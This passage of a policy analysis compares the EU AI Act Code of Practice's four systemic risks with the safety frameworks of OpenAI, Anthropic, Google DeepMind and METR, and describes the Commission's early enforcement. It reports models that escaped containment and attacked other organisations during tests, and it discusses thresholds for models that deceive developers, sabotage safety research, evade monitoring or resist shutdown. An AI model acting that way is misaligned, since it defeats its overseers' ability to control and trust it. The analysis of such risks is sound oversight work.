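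OpenAI gives two reasons for the gap. Much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. The company says it will keep working on nuclear and radiological threats with national security specialists.

METR made similar choices in the August 2025 edition of its *Example Safety and Security Framework*. It left out nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain, and radiological weapons because it expected them to kill relatively few people.

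These are good reasons to expect a low probability of harm, and a signatory can use them in its analysis, but they are weaker reasons to skip the analysis, because the Code's entry lists all four kinds of weapon. A tier for biological weapons may be enough formally, since the Code calls for tiers for each risk, not each weapon. The signatory should still be able to explain why a nuclear or radiological scenario does not need its own tier.

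The number of deaths is also a poor measure of the harm from radiological weapons. A bomb that scattered radioactive material might kill few people but close a port or a city centre for months. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on the EU market and public security, so such an attack could qualify. It could also meet OpenAI's example of a severe harm, which includes a billion dollars of damage from a single incident.

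OpenAI's CBRN tiers don't mention accidents either, although the Code's entry covers them.

The frameworks are more precise than the Code about whom a model helps and what baseline that help is compared with. OpenAI's Tier 2 covers models that give meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Tier 3 covers models that could help experts create a new and highly dangerous threat, or could make a biological threat without human help. These tiers roughly correspond to the Code's two tests of lower barriers and greater impact.

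Anthropic likewise separates known weapons from new ones. For new weapons, it asks whether a model could replace the world-leading specialist that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates would otherwise need to recruit. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

A fixed baseline stops many small increases from adding up unnoticed, but it becomes harder to test against over time. An experiment in 2026 would need a comparison group without modern AI, and many ordinary search engines now include AI.

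### Loss of control under other names

Most companies track a specific way that people might lose control of AI, but they don't all track the same one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI self-improvement. It lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, which have no thresholds yet. Amazon tracks only the full automation of AI research, and Microsoft tracks autonomy in general.

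Soon after the 2025 edition appeared, a commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. This makes some sense, because a model that can hack may also be able to escape its restrictions. But a model could mislead its developers without hacking, for instance by hiding flaws in the safety research they rely on.

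OpenAI's practice is now broader than that rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack uses about 20% more computing power.

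Anthropic has two thresholds related to loss of control. The one for misaligned systems depends on whether people rely heavily on a model, whether it has wide access to sensitive assets, and whether it is moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people. A model could reach this threshold without changing if the company used it to help train its successor. This is a good way to account for affordances, which the Code lists as sources of risk but does not require tiers to include.

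Anthropic's other threshold covers automated research. In principle it includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, because rapid progress in any of them could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, the company evaluates only AI research.

Tracking research automation may reveal a dangerous acceleration that the Code's entry does not cover because people are still directing the work. But a company that tracks only research automation would miss a model that does no research and resists being switched off.

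In its compliance document, OpenAI uses the Code's loss of control category and defines three tiers by autonomy, deception and the ability to avoid detection. It calls all three exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. Its description of how loss of control might arise omits several factors in the Code, including self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, though some of these appear in its examples, such as a Tier 3 model that can acquire resources while people actively try to stop it.

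OpenAI's definition also includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This category comes from SB 53 and is not in the Code, which would cover such behaviour only if it showed that people could no longer reliably direct the model.

### OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, but the company dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other means, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns and investigating misuse.

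Persuasion is a poor fit for the last criterion. It only partly met similar considerations that the drafters used in December 2024, but they kept manipulation on the list.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI's new framework for its clearer categories and its attention to self-replication, while others, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, were concerned. OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

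OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 covers manipulation again, but without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand, especially against influence operations.

This argument is reasonable as advice about safeguards. A developer may learn more from finding a network of fake accounts on its service than from a laboratory experiment. But the Code requires tiers for manipulation regardless of which safeguard works best, and researchers have already measured models' persuasiveness before release. Unless the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office contains such tiers, the company does not meet this part of Measure 4.1.

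OpenAI also defines the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its definition refers to distorting behaviour but not beliefs, and does not mention powerful decision-makers. A campaign that made millions of people believe a falsehood might still count if it influenced public opinion, one of OpenAI's examples. Privately deceiving one central banker would fit the definition less well.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its main framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. This resembles the Code's entry, although the framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or "severe". The company has since begun to develop the measurements such a threshold needs, through manipulation tests on Gemini 3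 Pro.

In August 2025, METR, which specializes in testing AI systems, gave detailed example tiers for three of the four risks but left the one for manipulation as a placeholder. This fits the view that manipulation is the hardest of the four to define a tier for, though METR may have had other reasons.

### Would OpenAI's top cyber tier satisfy the Code?

OpenAI's highest cyber tier is a useful test of the Code's demand for measurable capability tiers, including one that the model has not reached. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

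- With tools, it finds unknown flaws of every severity level "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack against hardened targets from start to finish.

Both describe capabilities, so the tier easily meets the first requirement. Measurement is harder because the tier does not say how many systems count as "many". Testers also cannot attack real power stations, so they have to use stand-ins, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

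OpenAI sets scores in advance on tests that approximate the tier. A low score can show that a model is below the tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also consults experts before making an overall judgement. The public document does not give the scores. If the full version gives them, the tier is probably measurable enough, though an outsider could not check the result.

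METR's August 2025 template has a clearer threshold. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If testers collected 40 such challenges and the model solved 20, it would reach the threshold. METR's earlier template, from before the Code was final, instead described attacks as sophisticated and large-scale as a state's operations, which is closer to the harm but much harder to test. Both approaches share a problem that METR noted in the earlier edition, which is that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm.

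OpenAI has the most difficulty with the requirement for a risk tier that its model has not reached. In September 2026, the company decided that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as able, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This closely matches the top tier in the compliance document.

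The published compliance document has no tier for cyber offence above Tier 3, so if Astra has reached Tier 3, OpenAI would need to add a Tier 4. It may already have done so in the version it gives the AI Office.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has a similar problem. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The September announcement of Astra's status still linked to the April 2025 edition.

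### Would Anthropic's research threshold?

For loss of control, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one of the most precise any company has published, and a model can reach it in either of two ways.

In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost.

In the second, AI progress becomes twice as fast, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, companies in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled only if a single year produces an 81-fold increase. A 40-fold increase would fall short, because it equals about 1.7 normal years of progress.

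The first case describes what the models can do, as the Code requires, but testing it would mean finding out whether they could replace an entire research staff. The second case can be calculated, but it measures the models' effect on the pace of progress. Factors such as new chips or extra staff also affect that pace, so Anthropic would have to decide how much of the change to attribute to AI. By the time it observed a doubling, the acceleration would already be under way. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, but a forecast is harder to verify.

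Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

On its own, this threshold would be doubtful as a tier under the Code, because it has numbers but no test that another team could easily repeat, and it covers only one of the ways people could lose control. Anthropic does not have to use it as a tier, because its compliance framework has separate tiers.

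METR's template has a lower research threshold that is easier to test. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or by making researchers more than twice as fast. Anthropic's threshold is based on overall progress rather than researchers' speed. If researchers worked more than twice as fast but had no more chips, overall progress might increase by only 20%, and the model would reach METR's threshold but not Anthropic's.

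METR also includes a separate tier for sabotage, which covers models that could undermine safety research, evade monitoring or take computing resources without permission. It separates sabotage from research ability because a model can be good at research without being good at sabotage. With this tier, METR comes closer to covering the Code's whole entry, but it attaches no numbers to the tier.

### Did companies shape the Code, or did the Code shape companies?

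The companies' frameworks predate the Code. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, more than a year before the Code's first draft. METR had proposed the idea behind such policies, and OpenAI acknowledges drawing on that proposal for its own approach. In December 2024, the drafters gave existing practice as one reason for listing a risk, so these frameworks influenced which risks were listed.

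When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it said it had long championed transparency, safety and accountability. The dates support the claim that it was early, although any company would want to present itself as a pioneer.

However, the drafters departed from the companies' frameworks on two points. They kept all four kinds of CBRN weapon while leading companies were concentrating on biology and chemistry. They also included manipulation in the March 2025 draft and kept it in July, even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April.

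After its publication, the Code in turn influenced developers' documents. OpenAI's compliance document describes cyber offence and CBRN almost word for word as the Code does. California's SB 53 could explain why OpenAI published such a document, but not why it includes manipulation, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only weapons, cyber-attacks, serious crimes by a model and loss of control. The inclusion of manipulation is therefore the best evidence that the Code itself influenced OpenAI's document, and probably Anthropic's too.

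Google DeepMind's case is less certain. Its September 2025 framework added manipulation two months after the final Code. The announcement also referred to models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, the same three verbs as in the Code's entry on loss of control. The phrase appears in Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment*, a blog post that wrongly credits the framework to OpenAI. The timing and wording suggest that the Code influenced Google, but the company could have reached the same conclusions through its own research.

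The extent of the Code's influence is unclear. OpenAI added manipulation to its compliance document but did not restore it to the framework it calls its foundation. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes legal duties for frontier developers and lists four risks: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. The Code also lists four, but Anthropic's list replaces manipulation with automated AI research and omits nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons. It is probably closer to what Anthropic would choose without the Code.

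A smaller signatory with no framework of its own could adopt the list by starting from METR's template instead of inventing its own categories. METR based the first version on the third draft of the Code and revised it for the final text. In November 2025, METR added the requirements of California's SB 53 and a key that marks whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither.

METR warns against treating the template as a model of good safety practice. It does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and it would not necessarily recommend the same measures if the law did not require them. A company that copied the template unchanged would also copy its gaps, including the missing nuclear and radiological tiers.

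The Future of Life Institute uses the Code to assess developers, including some that did not sign it. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares developers' practices with the Code's measures, and a companion comparison of risk governance includes Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

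## Who can change the list, and who checks that providers apply it?

Adding a fifth named risk or removing one of the four would require amending the Code, and there is no public sign that anyone is preparing to do so. The AI Office can change how providers apply the list much faster, through guidance and questions. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to enforce the duties behind the list, and so far it has asked mostly about models that escaped their developers' control.

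### Revising the Code

Article 56 of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating reviews of codes of practice, but it sets no dates. In the July 2025 statement that accompanies the European Commission's text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the Code. They proposed reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that providers could plan for them. Independent experts and others would contribute, though the process could be lighter than the nine months of drafting. Emergency updates would be possible "only in very rare and exceptional cases" and could take effect immediately.

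Because the code is voluntary, an amended text does not bind existing signatories until they sign it. An emergency update could therefore take effect immediately only if they had agreed in advance to accept one.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted such a mechanism. It and the AI Board have confirmed that the July 2025 text is adequate. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that assessment as the step before formal adoption. The confirmation covers only the July 2025 version, so a changed list would presumably need a new assessment. Under the chairs' timetable, the first review would be in July 2027.

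### Guidance and standards

Recital 9 requires signatories to interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The Office cannot use such guidance to add an entry to the list, but it can settle what an existing entry means. For instance, the entry on weapons covers models that "significantly" lower barriers but does not give a baseline for comparison. If guidance set the baseline as what people can do with only the internet, a developer could no longer argue that a new model falls outside the entry because it is only a small step beyond the last one.

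Guidance could matter even more for risks outside the four. If the AI Office adopted the model reading of systemic risk, on which all large-scale effects of a covered model count, signatories would have to apply the Code's specificity test in that light. Discrimination could then return to their assessments without any change to the list. (Had the drafters moved the list into guidelines, as the AI Office suggested in December 2024, the Commission could have rewritten the entries by itself.)

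In describing the start of enforcement, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address the four listed risks "and threats to fundamental rights", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The wording hints that the Commission does not think companies can normally leave fundamental rights out. But a press announcement is not guidance, and the phrase does not rule out the capability reading.

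Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. The Act does not require that standard to name the same four risks, so it could name more, or none, and a company could then leave the Code and follow the standard instead. International standards have a smaller role. Under Recital 4, signatories may be able to rely on them where they cover the chapter's provisions. A standard for testing hacking ability might therefore replace a company's own method, but the company would still have to assess cyber offence.

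### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level. An alert does not amend the Code, but signatories have to take information from the panel into account when they compile their list of possible risks. A warning about emotional dependence, for example, would oblige them to consider it.

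Several people on the panel helped write the list. The members named on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page include Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who led work on the safety chapter, as well as METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn. Their knowledge of the text is useful for enforcement, but it may also make the panel slower to conclude that the list was wrong.

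The panel's early agenda closely follows the four risks on the list. On 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed the scope of their work on evaluations, cyber risk, "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", CBRN risks and loss of control. The term "socio-technical" could cover some harms outside the list. At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel had discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This topic is close to the separate entry on automated AI research that the drafters dropped in December 2024.

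A separate body, the Advisory Forum, represents companies and civil society. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that at its meeting on 16 November, members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. They also elected as a co-chair Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a sharp critic of the shorter list. But the Code gives the Forum's advice no special status, so signatories would have to consider it only if the AI Office published it, endorsed it or passed it on.

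### What the AI Office learns from providers

Most of the AI Office's information comes from the companies it supervises. A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office then receives the framework, a report on each model before release, and reports of serious incidents. Outside evaluators provide a partial check, although the provider normally chooses them and controls their access.

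Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it does not help with incidents the company has missed. This is a particular weakness for loss of control, which often involves a failure to notice what is happening.

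In November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their computing power and test results. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

The AI Office needs staff to verify that providers apply the list. The chairs had recommended 100 people for its safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. Before enforcement began, the Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It has since gained a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

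People outside the AI Office can also report violations, but not everyone has a channel. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers, which the chairs had asked for, and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. An engineer who knew that her employer had skipped its manipulation tests could therefore report it, but a voter who suspected this could not use the general tool.

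### What the Commission can do

The Commission can, roughly in this order, request documents and information, test a model itself, require a company to correct a problem, and restrict or end the model's availability in the EU. For intentional or negligent breaches, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, because 3% of turnover is only €3 million.

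Since 10 August 2026, an implementing regulation has governed how the Commission uses its powers to evaluate models and fine providers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the regulation covers, including the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings.

The power to evaluate matters most for the list, because it lets the Commission check a company's conclusion as well as its paperwork. If a developer reported that its model fell below its highest tier for manipulation, the Commission could have experts run their own persuasion trial. Fines may matter less at first. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could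 hurt a company more than a fine.

### What it has done so far

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is more plausible.

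The Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It sent copyright questions to a larger group, about 20 companies according to her and more than 30 according to Euractiv. The safety questions covered protecting models from theft "by humans or AI" (her words, as reported in French by Euractiv), the access that companies give outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out outside evaluations.

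Each of these subjects relates to more than one entry on the list. For example, storing a model securely makes it less likely that criminals will steal it for cyber-attacks, or that the model will copy itself elsewhere.

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Both may be right, because according to Euractiv companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission can fine them for not answering only after it sends another request. The difference has had little practical effect, because by early November every company had answered and the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

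On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions, some contributed by the Scientific Panel, to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It asked for all cases in which models had broken out of containment, and asked which models were responsible, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

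These questions concern loss of control, and also cyber offence to the extent that agents broke into other companies' systems. No publicly known step has specifically addressed weapons or manipulation. Virkkunen told TVN24 that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons could become a challenge later. That order of priorities is understandable after the summer of 2026, but the Code requires companies to assess all four risks now.

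In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had called the Commission's work on the two companies an investigation. But in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that requests for information come first and that investigations may follow, which suggests that no formal proceedings had begun. By early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation, restriction or fine for a general-purpose model. Its requests of 2 December to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps were made under the Digital Services Act and did not concern the listed risks, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports.

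### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked other organisations during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers therefore argue the Act does not cover these incidents. If they are right, the regulator would have no authority over the incidents that provide the clearest evidence so far on one of the four risks.

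A Commission official gave the opposing view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This explains why the November questions cover whether the EU was affected.

The official's position has some support in Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. On a stricter reading, this duty begins only once a model is on the market, when its provider must look back at how it was developed. Signatories would find it harder to argue this, since they have recognised that assessment should continue throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law. This could well be the first dispute over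 these rules to reach a court.

### Companies that have not signed

The Commission judges a company that has not signed the Code against Article 55 itself. The company must show that it complies by other adequate means, but it has no formal duty to use the list, define risk tiers or follow the Code's reporting timetable. The AI Office puts questions to companies beyond the main Western signatories. Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that firms in China had received some, though she did not name the firms or say which set of questions they received.

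In practice, the Code is still the benchmark. Mätzler concludes from the August requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". For the safety chapter, that is close to expecting every provider of a top-class model to cover the four risks.

If Meta offered such a model in the EU and left manipulation out of its assessment, it could argue, unlike a signatory, that manipulation is not specific to advanced models. It could cite the persuasion experiment with one of its small Llama models. But the Commission could dispute what that experiment proves, and Meta would probably find it easier to assess the risk than to win the argument.

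For risks outside the four specified ones, a company that has not signed the Code may be more exposed to enforcement than a signatory. A signatory that excludes biased hiring can point to the Code's test of specificity and to the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Meta, which has not signed, could rely only on its own reading of Article 3(65). Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine, and Meta has made none.
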